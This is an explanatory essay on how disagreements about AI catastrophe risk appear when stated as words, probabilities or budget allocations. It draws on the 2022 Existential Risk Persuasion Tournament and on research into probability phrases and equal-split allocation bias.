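# Do disagreements about AI risk shrink when people are asked how to spend money on it?

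## Three ways to state a disagreement about AI risk, and how to tell whether it has shrunk

People who study advanced AI disagree widely about the chance, which many of them call "p(doom)", that it will cause a catastrophe such as human extinction. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) puts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy at one end of the range, with an estimate of 99%, and Yann LeCun, another prominent AI researcher, at the other, with the belief that the chance is effectively zero. Yet people with very different estimates sometimes give similar answers about how to divide a budget. A 2022 forecasting tournament asked for both probabilities and budgets. Similar budgets might mean that the disagreement matters less in practice than it seems to, or that asking about money is a poor way to reveal it.

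The same disagreement can look large or small depending on how it is stated. Suppose Ruth and Daniel advise a foundation. Ruth calls an AI catastrophe this century "a realistic possibility", and Daniel calls it "highly unlikely". Asked for probabilities, Ruth says 3% and Daniel says 0.3%. Both give 1% to a catastrophic pandemic and 0.5% to a catastrophic nuclear war. The foundation then gives each of them $100 million to divide among the three risks. Ruth gives AI $36 million, pandemics $34 million and nuclear war $30 million. Daniel gives AI $30 million, pandemics $38 million and nuclear war $32 million. Their descriptions of the AI risk contradict each other and their probabilities for it differ by a factor of ten, but the amounts they give it differ by $6 million out of $100 million.

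### What one phrase means to different readers

*Words of Estimative Probability* (Kent, 1964), the classic study of probability words, discusses an official American intelligence estimate from March 1951. The estimate stated that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's allies "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who sat on the board that approved the sentence, had in mind odds of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, but a senior State Department official had read the phrase as meaning something much lower. Kent then asked the other board members what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%, even though they had agreed on the wording.

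As a remedy, Kent drew up a table that assigned numbers to a few phrases. "Almost certain" meant about 93%, "probable" meant about 75%, and, near the bottom, "almost certainly not" meant about 7%, give or take five points. Many disagreements about AI risk fall at the bottom of that table. Ruth's 3% counts as "almost certainly not", but Daniel's 0.3% falls between that range and "impossibility", where the table has no phrase.

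The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science, later adopted a similar table. In its 2007 report, "very likely" meant a probability above 90%, and "very unlikely" meant one below 10%. To test whether readers understood the terms this way, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, gave 223 volunteers 13 sentences from the report, four of them reworded, and asked what probability the writers had intended. A quarter of the volunteers read "very likely" as less than 70%. Among those who saw no numbers in the sentences, the median reading of "very unlikely" was 33%, the same as for "unlikely".

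Half of the sentences with a low-probability term contained a double negative, which may have confused some readers, although answers did not differ systematically between sentences that used the same term. Letting volunteers consult the panel's table helped only a little. Printing the numerical range beside each phrase helped more, reducing the share of best estimates outside the intended range from 53% to 41%. In a later version of the experiment, run in 24 countries, 27% of people who saw only words understood the panel's meaning, compared with 40% of those who also saw numbers, Verma, Howgego and Padma reported for the news site SciDev.Net.

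Ruth's and Daniel's phrases appear in a recent and much larger dataset. *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this* describes an online quiz, designed by Adam Kucharski, that more than 5,000 people took. "Realistic possibility" produced the widest variation of any phrase in the quiz, although British officials define it as a 40–50% chance. Thimons (2026), in *Tidy Tuesday*, calculated from the same data that the middle 80% of answers ran from 25% to 80% for "realistic possibility" and from 1% to 20% for "highly unlikely". "Highly unlikely" is more precise when measured in percentage points, with a spread of 19 against 55, but far less precise when measured as a ratio, because the top of its range is twenty times the bottom, compared with about three times for "realistic possibility".

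*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) cites an older synthesis of 20 studies that found populations broadly agreed on the meaning of most of 52 expressions of probability, with "possible" as the notable exception. But agreement between group averages is little help to two people in an argument. Teigen (2022) notes in a review of the field, *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, that individuals vary in how they interpret these expressions more than most people seem aware of. Professional experience does not eliminate this variation. Ebert, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, found high variance among avalanche forecasters as well as among the skiers and climbers who read their forecasts.

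Wording can hide a disagreement, as it did on Kent's board, but it can also create one. In *The two faces of probability*, the psychologist Karl Halvor Teigen (2025) told students about a lottery of 1,000 tickets, with ten prizes of $100 and a top prize of $1,000. When asked how much it was "possible" to win, most wrote $1,000. They gave the same answer when asked how much it was "almost impossible" to win. Two people who knew the exact odds could therefore disagree about whether winning the top prize was possible. Phrases also draw attention to either the chance that something will happen or the chance that it won't, and this affects decisions. People will try a treatment that has "some possibility" of helping, but pass over one whose benefit is "somewhat uncertain".

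Severity also distorts how people interpret probability phrases, and an AI catastrophe would be among the most severe outcomes possible. According to research reviewed in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), people read the same phrase as a higher probability when the consequences are worse, even when the events are equally common.

Surveys that ask people to agree or disagree with statements have the same problems. In Field's survey of 111 AI experts, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. Those figures add up to 120%, so at least about a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements. A person can consistently think a risk is exaggerated and still worth some concern. But a reporter who cited only one of the figures could write a story about consensus or about scepticism, depending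 on which they chose.

### What a number leaves open

Numbers remove much of this vagueness if they refer to the same event, but often they do not. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates by well-known figures and warns that many give no time frame, and that "doom" may mean extinction, permanent disempowerment or some broader existential catastrophe. Sources also report different estimates for the same person. *The AI Risk Spectrum* gives the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's estimate as 10–20%, while *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives it as about 50%. Forecasting researchers address the ambiguity about events by specifying the event in advance, for example by defining a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of people within five years.

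A well-defined probability still does not settle what anyone should spend. The first missing piece is tractability, meaning how much the risk falls for each unit of money or effort. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) propose judging a policy by its absolute risk reduction:

absolute risk reduction = probability of the catastrophe without the policy − probability with it

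Dividing the result by the policy's cost gives a figure that a funder can compare across policies and risks. The starting probability matters, because halving a risk of 1 in 1,000 achieves more than halving a risk of 1 in 100,000, but so does the share of the risk that the policy removes. Suppose Ruth expects $100 million of research to remove a hundredth of the AI risk, taking it from 3% to 2.97%. Daniel expects the same research to remove a tenth, taking it from 0.3% to 0.27%. Both expect a reduction of 0.03 percentage points, so they value the programme equally even though they disagree tenfold about the danger. People can also agree that catastrophe is nearly certain but disagree about spending, because someone who thinks nothing can prevent it has no reason to fund prevention.

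The best choice also depends on the budget. Karger and colleagues imagine three policies: one costs $1 million and cuts a risk by 1%, another costs $100 million and cuts it by 2%, and a third costs $1 billion and cuts it by 5%. The $1 million policy cuts the most risk per dollar by far. But a government that can spend up to $100 million on a single policy should choose the $100 million one, because it cuts the most risk within that limit.

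The same paper describes a hypothetical society that spends $10 billion a year watching for asteroids. Advisers who want to save the most lives should ask whether some of that money would do more against engineered pandemics, but many will treat the existing programme as fixed and argue only about additions to it. Two people can therefore agree on every probability and still divide funds differently, because only one is willing to reconsider existing spending.

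The remaining pieces are matters of value. People differ over how much weight to give future generations, and over whether wrongly acting is worse than wrongly failing to act. *The Economics of p(doom)* therefore treats how much society should pay to remove the risk as a separate question from how large the risk is. Money spent on AI could also be spent on other things. Daniel may accept that $100 million would buy a real reduction in risk and still prefer to spend it on hospitals.

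### Four questions about money

Researchers can ask several different questions to turn beliefs about risk into spending, and they can't infer the answer to one from the answer to another.

A fixed-budget question asks how to divide a given sum, or a given number of staff, among several risks, as in the foundation's request to split $100 million among AI, pandemics and nuclear war. To answer it, a person only needs a view of how the risks, and the chances of reducing them, compare. A third adviser, Helen, might put each risk at a tenth of Ruth's estimate, which would be 0.3% for AI, 0.1% for pandemics and 0.05% for nuclear war. If Ruth and Helen both divide the money in proportion to risk, each gives 67% to AI, 22% to pandemics and 11% to nuclear war. Because their budgets are identical, the foundation learns nothing about the tenfold disagreement between them.

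A budget-size question would reveal that disagreement, for example "How much should the government spend each year on preventing an AI catastrophe, given that the money must come from higher taxes or from other programmes?" The answer depends on the absolute size of the risk, its tractability, and the value of what is at stake. If Ruth and Helen agree on the last two, they should now give very different answers.

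Marginal allocation is the division of extra resources, given what funders already spend, as in "Where should the next $10 million go?" Someone who fears pandemics more than AI might still send it to AI because they think the best pandemic projects are already funded. Fixed-budget questions sometimes don't make clear whether the $100 million is all the money in the world for these risks or an addition to it. Two respondents may then answer different questions and only appear to agree or disagree.

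A priority question asks whether something should get more, the same or less, without naming an amount or a cost. An example is "Should society give research on AI safety more priority than it does now?" Ruth and Daniel could both answer "more" even if Ruth meant ten times as much and Daniel meant 10% more. The statement that many AI scientists signed in 2023, which Field quotes, says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". It gives no probability or sum, so people who put the risk at 1% and people who put it at 50% could both sign it in good faith.

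### Measuring whether the gap has shrunk

Suppose Ruth's and Daniel's answers are the medians of two camps. Whether the camps disagree less about money than about probability depends on how we measure disagreement.

| Measure | Probability of an AI catastrophe (3% and 0.3%) | AI's share of the budget (36% and 30%) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio of medians | 10 | 1.2 | Shrank |
| Difference in percentage points | 2.7 | 6 | Grew |
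| Rank of AI among the three risks | First and third | First and third | None |

A reader could therefore use the same four numbers to report convergence, divergence or no change, because probabilities of catastrophe and budget shares lie on different scales. Small probabilities can differ by a factor of ten or a thousand and still be within one or two percentage points of each other. Budget shares must add up to 100%, so when there are only a few items, most of the shares will be sizeable.

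Part of the apparent convergence is arithmetic. If Ruth divided the money in proportion to her three probabilities, AI would get 3 parts out of 4.5, or 67%. If Daniel did the same, AI would get 0.3 parts out of 1.8, or 17%. Their probabilities for AI differ by a factor of ten, but their budget shares differ by only a factor of four, even though neither has changed their mind. The tenfold difference reappears when AI's share is compared with the share for everything else, which gives a ratio of 2 to 1 for Ruth and 0.2 to 1 for Daniel.

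Proportional division is a useful benchmark, although nobody ought to follow it as a rule, since it ignores tractability. Ruth and Daniel chose budgets much closer together than 67% and 17%, so something besides arithmetic brought them together. They may both believe that money achieves more against pandemics than against AI. Or both may have leaned towards equal shares, as people commonly do whatever the options are.

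Rank order avoids the problem of scale by ignoring the size of the gaps. Karger and colleagues describe a series of increasingly demanding comparisons between schools of thought. The first is only whether both sides rank one item above another, a later one is whether they see the gaps between items as roughly equal, and the last is whether they agree on the multiples. Two camps can agree on the order of the items without agreeing on anything further.

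Medians also don't show how much the camps overlap. If every member of Ruth's camp gave AI between 34% and 38%, and every member of Daniel's gave it between 28% and 32%, anyone could tell which camp a budget came from, and the six-point gap between the medians would mark a sharp division. If both camps ranged from 10% to 60%, the same gap would be almost no help in guessing which camp a person belonged to.

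The remaining measure compares each person's risk estimates with how they allocate the money. Researchers can calculate the correlation across people, to see whether those who fear AI more also give more money to reducing its risks, and across risks, to see whether each person gives more to the ones they think are larger. If the correlation is near zero, researchers should be cautious about interpreting similar budgets. People may have had good reasons not to match spending to the size of a risk, such as differences in tractability. But they may also have divided the money without considering their beliefs about risk, in which case similar budgets would be no evidence that those beliefs had moved closer together.

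### What a clean test would need

A clean test would ask the same people for both their probabilities and their budgets. If the two sets of answers come from different samples, researchers can't calculate the correlation between them and may mistake a difference between the samples for a difference between the questions. Kucharski's *CAPphrase* describes a quiz on probability phrases that could serve as a model. Each participant compared pairs of phrases and then gave every phrase a number, which made it possible to check people's comparisons against their own numbers. Each participant also saw one pair twice, with the order reversed, so the data show how often people contradict themselves. A study of AI risk would need a similar repeat, because a gap between two camps means little if it is no larger than the gap between one person's answers ten minutes apart.

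Researchers should randomize the order of the two questions. Someone who has just given a probability of 3% may feel obliged to choose a budget to match, and someone who has just given AI a third of the money may raise the probability to justify it. If half the participants start with each question, researchers can measure the effect of order. In Kucharski's quiz, too, people gave slightly higher numbers to phrases that came later in the list.

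Finally, the spending answers should affect real money, because people can easily divide hypothetical millions out of politeness. If the question sets a fixed budget, the researchers could pick one participant's answer at random and make actual donations according to it, so that each dollar for AI is a dollar less for pandemic work. This would not show how large a budget people would support. To learn that, the study would have to let participants keep what they don't give, or name the programme that would lose the money.

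## The 2022 tournament that asked for both probabilities and budgets

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament came close to the clean test described above, because its organisers asked the same people for both probabilities and budgets. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of unusually accurate short-run forecasts, and 80 experts in fields such as AI, nuclear weapons and biological threats. A summary of the AI results by Hadshar and the institute gives these two numbers the other way round, but it also counts AI forecasts from 88 superforecasters, which would be impossible if there were only 80.

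The organisers found the superforecasters through Good Judgment Inc., a forecasting company. Each had either earned the label in a 2015 study or come near the top of the company's later tournaments. To find experts, the organisers advertised and approached university departments, research laboratories and organisations that work on existential risk, according to Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*

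The tournament had four stages. Participants first forecast alone and wrote down their reasons. Later they joined teams, argued, revised their forecasts, and wrote a joint summary of the best arguments for the team's median forecast and for higher and lower ones. The organisers paid bonuses to people who wrote persuasive arguments and predicted other participants' forecasts well. They asked about the most dangerous biological questions only in surveys before and after the tournament, because they feared that debating them would produce ideas useful to an attacker.

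Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, explains in the 80,000 Hours interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that the organisers split existential catastrophe into two kinds of event. Extinction risk was the chance that the human population falls below 5,000, and catastrophic risk was the chance that more than 10% of people die within five years. Superforecasters ranked AI and nuclear weapons differently on these two measures, which may have affected how they divided the money.

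### How the organisers scored forecasts about 2100

Most forecasting tournaments wait for the event and then reward whoever came closest. That doesn't work for 2100, and it works even less well for extinction, since nobody would be left to collect the prize. For dates after 2030 the organisers therefore used a method called reciprocal scoring:

1. Each participant gives a probability for the event, such as extinction caused by AI by 2100.
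2. The same participant predicts what the superforecasters will answer and what the experts will answer.
3. The organisers compare those predictions with the two groups' real answers, and the participants who came closest get the highest scores.

The superforecasters' median probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38%, and the AI experts' was 3%. Someone who predicted that these medians would be 0.5% and 2% would have scored well, and someone who predicted 5% and 15% would have scored badly, regardless of their own beliefs about AI.

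The method assumes that people who are good at judging what others think are also good at judging the world. Hadshar cites evidence that this holds for short-range forecasts, but nobody knows whether it holds over decades. The scores may also reflect how well participants knew each other's views. Superforecasters scored higher than experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a small community whose members have spent years discussing forecasts. The two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts.

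High scorers gave lower risk estimates and disagreed less. The median estimate for AI extinction by 2100 was 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters and 0.24% among the top fifth of AI experts. The ratio between the groups fell from about eight to under three. However, the expert figure comes from only five people, and the method may have selected them for their views. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that strong believers in AI risk overestimated other people's long-range forecasts. Anyone who makes that mistake gets a low score, so a group of high scorers will contain few people with very high estimates.

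### The AI forecasts

The table gives the median forecasts from the end of the tournament.

| Event | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction caused by AI | Superforecasters (88) | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction caused by AI | AI experts (29) | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | Superforecasters (88) | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | AI experts (30) | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

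Whether the gap between the groups shrinks or grows for later dates depends on the measure, as it did for Ruth and Daniel. The experts' median probability of extinction is 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030, 37 times for 2050 and 8 times for 2100, but the difference grows from 0.02 to 1.07 to 2.62 percentage points.

AI also had the largest gap between the two groups in percentage points, and nuclear war the smallest, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. For all causes together, the median expert gave a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 6% chance of extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%.

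Individuals disagreed much more widely than these medians show. A comment under *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* gives the 5th and 95th percentiles of the tournament's forecasts for AI extinction by 2100 as roughly one in a million and 37%. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* counts between five and eight superforecasters, depending on the question, who put an extinction risk at exactly zero.

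The teams' written arguments were mainly about whether sufficiently advanced AI would arrive this century and whether it would have any practical way to kill almost everyone. Participants with low forecasts pointed out that millions of people live in very remote places, and that an AI system would gain little by hunting them down. Participants with high forecasts listed possible means, such as engineered diseases and nuclear weapons, and argued that an AI might need to succeed only once.

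In a survey after the tournament, participants forecast the probability of extinction on the assumption that by 2070 cheap AI systems could fully replace human labour, or had changed the world as profoundly. The median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% among the superforecasters who answered, and the experts' median rose from 2% to 6%. The ratio between the groups fell only from about nine to six, which suggests that most of the disagreement concerned what would happen after such AI arrived. For extinction by 2200, on the same assumption, the medians were 3% for superforecasters and 7% for experts. Unlike the tournament, the survey didn't define extinction as a population below 5,000, so its answers aren't strictly comparable with the earlier forecasts.

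### Four months of argument, and few changed minds

Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active, and even though the organisers paid for persuasion. Karger and Rosenberg's team say this would be puzzling if participants weighed evidence as ideal reasoners do, since people who share their evidence for four months should end up closer together. They suggest that participants instead looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, and did so more freely on distant questions, where the outcome was unlikely to embarrass them. As support, they note that strong believers in AI risk made especially extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run. But the same pattern would appear if those participants sincerely expected little harm until AI systems became far more capable.

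Some participants blamed the format. In comments under the institute's announcement, one described spending about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast and then waiting, often for more than a week, for feedback, by which time the details had faded. That participant's team consisted of about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. Another said they had often changed their mind in conversation but doubted they ever had in a comment thread, and had wanted to set up calls. A third commenter noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The tournament is therefore good evidence that written debate among strangers, many of whom leave, does little to settle the question of AI risk, but weaker evidence that no other method could settle it.

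The groups moved further apart on one biological question. Williams reports that the superforecasters' median for extinction by an engineered pathogen fell about tenfold between the opening and closing surveys, while the biorisk experts' median rose slightly. But the organisers had kept this question out of the debates. Also, only seven of the 14 biorisk experts answered the closing survey, so the change may partly reflect who stayed.

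### Three questions about resources

Both surveys also asked participants to divide resources among a list of risks, in three ways:

- **$10,000.** Participants divided "an additional $10,000" for "X-risk avoidance", where "X-risk" is short for existential risk.
- **100 researchers.** They divided the time of "100 new researchers", all of them generalists who could work effectively in many fields.
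- **$50 billion.** They imagined a world in which no government, institution or private person was yet trying to spend anything on "catastrophic risk avoidance", and divided $50 billion among the risks.

All three are fixed-budget questions. The first two also ask about marginal allocation, while the $50 billion question asks for a complete budget.

Both groups answered three questions in each of two surveys, and AI received the largest share in eleven of the twelve results. The exception was the $50 billion question in the closing survey, where superforecasters gave the most to nuclear risk and the second most to AI. They had put AI first on that question before the tournament. The two groups' estimates of the risk of extinction from AI differed eightfold, but they nearly always agreed on which risk should get the most.

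Hadshar's text gives the ranking but not the size of the shares, the spread within each group, or the correlation between people's forecasts and their budgets. On a list of five risks, superforecasters could have given AI 25% of the money and experts 80%, and both groups would still have ranked it first.

The questions were also hypothetical. Participants could earn money for good forecasts and persuasive arguments, but dividing an imaginary $50 billion cost them nothing.

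### How a fixed budget cancels the level of risk

Some of the agreement could follow from the form of the question, which is also why Ruth and Helen chose identical budgets despite their tenfold disagreement. Suppose one person puts the risk from AI at *a* and the risk from nuclear war at *n*, and another person puts both risks *k* times higher. If the second person divides the money in proportion to risk, AI's share is

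(k × a) ÷ (k × a + k × n) = a ÷ (a + n)

The *k* cancels, so both people give AI the same share, whether *k* is 2 or 1,000.

This doesn't depend on proportional division. Someone who wants to remove as much risk as possible will put each dollar where it removes the most. If all the risks are *k* times higher, and money removes the same fraction of each as before, every dollar removes *k* times as much risk wherever it goes, so the best division stays the same.

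The tournament's medians seem to fit this account well. For extinction by 2100, superforecasters gave 0.38% for AI and 0.074% for nuclear weapons, a ratio of 5.1 to 1. Experts gave 3% and 0.55%, a ratio of 5.5 to 1. The experts' estimates were seven to eight times higher for both risks, but dividing money between the two risks in proportion to the estimates would give AI 84% under the superforecasters' figures and 85% under the experts'.

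Those two figures, though, come from different groups of experts. The 3% is the median of 29 AI experts, and the 0.55% is the median of 13 nuclear experts, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk?* That paper also gives nuclear forecasts from other groups. The table compares each nuclear forecast with the AI experts' 3%.

| Who gave the nuclear forecast | Nuclear extinction by 2100 | Ratio of AI to nuclear | AI's share of a proportional split |
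|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear experts (13) | 0.55% | 5.5 to 1 | 85% |
| General existential-risk experts (14) | 0.7% | 4.3 to 1 | 81% |
| Experts in other fields (44) | 0.19% | 16 to 1 | 94% |

The third row probably comes closest to what the AI experts believed, because on a nuclear question they count as experts in another field. Its ratio is about three times the superforecasters' ratio, so the close match between 5.1 and 5.5 is partly due to the choice of panel. AI is still well ahead in every row, with a share between 81% and 94%. That lead could explain why both groups put AI first, but it doesn't show that they wanted the same budget.

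Budget shares can also look similar when the ratios behind them are very different, because a risk that already dominates the list has little room for its share to grow. The philosopher Toby Ord, in a 2020 book, put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2120 at 10% for AI and 0.1% for nuclear war. His ratio between these risks is 100 to 1 and the superforecasters' is about 5 to 1, although Hadshar writes that they agree on it. A proportional split would give AI 99% of the money on Ord's figures and 84% on the superforecasters'.

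Individual participants' estimates provide better evidence for the cancelling effect. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pathogens and nuclear weapons, and the institute describes these correlations as high. Much of the disagreement about AI may therefore be part of a broader disagreement about how dangerous the century is, which a fixed budget removes. If people agreed about every other risk and differed only about AI, the effect would not appear, and their budgets would differ too.

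None of this proves that participants thought about risk when they divided the money. A useful test would be to check how much the superforecasters who put a risk at exactly zero gave to it. If they still gave it a tenth of the money, something other than their stated beliefs must have guided them, perhaps the common habit of giving every item on a list some of the money.

### Why superforecasters once put nuclear risk first

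Hadshar and the institute suggest that participants saw AI as underfunded. Superforecasters might think that nuclear risk deserves more money in total, but the next $10,000 would do more good if spent on AI. The $50 billion question, which starts from no spending, would then reflect their view of the total. AI's share was also smallest on that question, for both groups and in both surveys.

The difference in wording may also explain the change. The $10,000 question mentions "X-risk", and the $50 billion question mentions "catastrophic risk". Superforecasters thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction by 2100, but they thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe (4% against 2.13%). Superforecasters who took the wording seriously would therefore have had a reason to change the order. Experts would not, because their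 median forecasts were higher for AI on both measures. For catastrophe, the AI experts gave 12% for AI and the nuclear experts gave 8% for nuclear weapons.

For each set of medians, the table shows a budget divided among three risks in proportion to their forecast size. Each pathogen forecast is the sum of the closing survey's medians for natural and engineered pathogens.

| Group and outcome by 2100 | AI | Nuclear weapons | Pathogens |
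|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, extinction | 82% | 16% | 3% |
| Superforecasters, catastrophe | 27% | 50% | 23% |
| Experts, extinction | 66% | 12% | 22% |
| Experts, catastrophe | 50% | 34% | 16% |

The expert rows combine three panels, and only seven biorisk experts supplied the pathogen figures, so the percentages are rough, but the order is still informative. Of the four rows, nuclear weapons rank first only in the superforecasters' catastrophe forecasts, and the superforecasters' answer to the $50 billion question was the only result in which nuclear risk came first. AI's share is also lower in both catastrophe rows, which matches its smaller share of the $50 billion. The wording can therefore explain everything the organisers' account does, without assuming anything about how well funded each risk already is.

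But neither account explains why superforecasters put AI first on the same question before the tournament, since the opening survey already asked for a complete budget and used the words "catastrophic risk". Participants may have started to take "catastrophic" more literally after months of forecasting events that would kill more than 10% of people. Some superforecasters also left, and between 73 and 78 of the original 89 were counted in the closing survey. Or AI and nuclear risk may have been nearly tied both times, so that a few changed answers were enough to reverse their order. The order alone can't settle which of these happened, but the percentages would help.

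The question about researchers slightly supports the organisers' explanation. It mentions neither existential nor catastrophic risk, and superforecasters put AI first on it in both surveys, as they would if they thought AI needed extra people. But they may have assumed that it was about existential risk, like the $10,000 question. A proper test would give some participants $50 billion for "existential risk avoidance" in a hypothetical world without existing spending, and others an extra $10,000 for "catastrophic risk avoidance". If nuclear risk came first only in the hypothetical world, the organisers would be right. If it came first wherever the word "catastrophic" appeared, the wording would explain the result.

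### Who took part, and what outside reviewers wanted

Many of the experts had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and in which many people prioritize AI risk. About 42% of experts said they had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters, according to a passage from the tournament report quoted in a comment on the announcement. These ties may have raised the experts' AI forecasts, making the disagreement about probabilities look larger than it would be among AI researchers in general. They may also have affected the experts' budgets, since people in the movement often discuss which risks other funders neglect. They are a less plausible explanation for the superforecasters' budgets, since so few superforecasters had been to a meetup.

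The people classed as experts were also at very different stages of their careers. Williams says the 14 biorisk experts included eight graduate students, four policy researchers, two medical doctors and one professor, with some people counted more than once. Williams warns against treating this group as representative of its field, because the organisers recruited partly among people interested in existential risk.

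The Unjournal, which publishes evaluations of research papers, released two of the tournament report, one in July (The Unjournal, 2024) and another in August. The organisation later commented under the institute's announcement that the published version of the paper may have taken up some of the evaluators' points but left out several major ones, including a request for more statistical inference. It based this comparison on an assessment by the AI model Claude and invited the researchers to reply. More inference would be particularly useful for the expert ratios, since a median from 13 people can move a good deal when one or two change their answers.

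### How the short-run forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, events had settled 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. Both groups had underestimated progress in AI. The table, based on the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*, shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

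| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a mathematics test | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better here because they had expected faster progress, but the same tendency made them less accurate on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median superforecaster had predicted 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. Individual forecasters in both groups also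 failed to beat the simple rules of assuming no change or extending the current trend.

The institute found almost no correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk, so these results give a funder little help in deciding whose view of AI risk to trust. The most accurate quarter of participants was not clearly more or less worried than the rest. More questions will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and experts gave it 9%.

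Participants made their last forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Faster AI progress since then could easily change the superforecasters' order of priorities, though it doesn't necessarily mean greater danger. Their median for a nuclear catastrophe was less than twice their median for an AI catastrophe. If they have since doubled the AI figure and left the nuclear one unchanged, AI would come first on both measures, and the wording of the $50 billion question would no longer give them a reason to put nuclear risk ahead.

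## Why budget splits drift toward equal shares

People who disagree about AI may still submit similar budgets because people tend to give each option a roughly equal share when dividing a sum. The amount one option gets therefore depends partly on how many options are listed. Psychologists and economists have studied this tendency mainly with retirement savings, charities and company budgets, but it could affect any fixed-budget question, including those in the 2022 tournament.

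### Retirement funds, charities and student aid

In *Naive Diversification Strategies in Retirement Saving Plans* (2001), the economists Shlomo Benartzi and Richard Thaler asked employees of the University of California, Los Angeles, to divide hypothetical savings between two funds. One group had a stock fund and a bond fund, another had a stock fund and a "balanced" fund of half stocks and half bonds, and a third had the balanced fund and the bond fund. According to Fox, Bardolet and Lieb's (2005) chapter in *Experimental Business Research Volume III*, 21% to 34% of each group chose an exactly even split, making it the most common answer in all three.

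This habit changed how much risk people took. In the experiment, employees offered a stock fund and a bond fund put 54% of their savings into stocks on average. Those offered a stock fund and a balanced fund put 46% into the stock fund, but half of the balanced fund was also in stocks, so their total was 73%. Benartzi and Thaler found a similar pattern in 170 real retirement plans, where 62% of the funds on offer were stock funds and nearly 62% of the money was in stocks. Employers may have picked funds to suit their workers, so the experiment is better evidence of cause and effect.

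People can also divide money differently when the same options are grouped differently, an effect researchers call partition dependence. In one experiment that Fox, Bardolet and Lieb describe, executive MBA students divided a fictional company's capital, some among its three product divisions and others among the six regional subdivisions that made up those divisions. The health-care division had a single subdivision, so it was one item on either list. Its median share was 33% on the list of three and 20% on the list of six, close to the 33% and 17% that an equal split would have given it. Bardolet, Fox and Lovallo (2011), in *Corporate Capital Allocation*, argue that the same tendency helps explain why large companies move money from strong divisions to weak ones.

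In an experiment from *How subjective grouping of options influences choice and allocation* (Fox, Ratner and Lieb, 2005), participants divided a hypothetical donation among one international fund and four local ones. *Partition dependence in financial aid distribution to income categories* (Xing, Williams and colleagues, 2020) reports that the international fund got 21% when all five were listed side by side, and 55% when the four local funds were grouped under a single "local" heading. AI's share of a catastrophe budget might likewise depend on whether the list has one entry for pandemics or separate entries for natural, accidental and deliberate ones.

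Fox, Ratner and Lieb also asked graduate students how a university should divide financial aid among new students, by family income. One list split incomes up to $75,000 into five brackets and put all higher incomes in one, while the other did the reverse. The instructions said that the brackets were arbitrary and that 0% and 100% were acceptable answers. Families earning up to $75,000 got 96% of the aid when their incomes were split into five brackets, but 48% when they were grouped into one.

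### Starting from equal shares and adjusting too little

Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, found the same pattern in probability judgments and proposed an explanation that also fits budgets:

1. A person looks at the categories on the list and counts, say, five.
2. They start by giving each category an equal share, here 20%. Fox and Clemen call this the "ignorance prior", because it suits someone who knows nothing that separates the categories.
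3. They move each share up or down to reflect what they know.
4. They stop too soon, so the final answer stays too close to 20%.

In one experiment, members of the Decision Analysis Society, who study decision-making professionally, gave probabilities for how many members the society would have in five years. Half of them saw "more than 1,000" as one of five ranges, and their median probability for it was 12%. The others saw four separate ranges above 1,000, and their median probabilities for those ranges added up to 27%.

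The drift toward equal shares was weaker when people knew more about the subject. MBA students judged the chance that a stock index would end the year at 4,000 or below. The possible values were divided into four ranges, with either one or three of them covering 4,000 or below. For the Jakarta index, which the median student claimed to know nothing about, the median answers were exactly 25% and 75%, as if the students had only counted ranges. For the more familiar NASDAQ, they were 25% and 50%.

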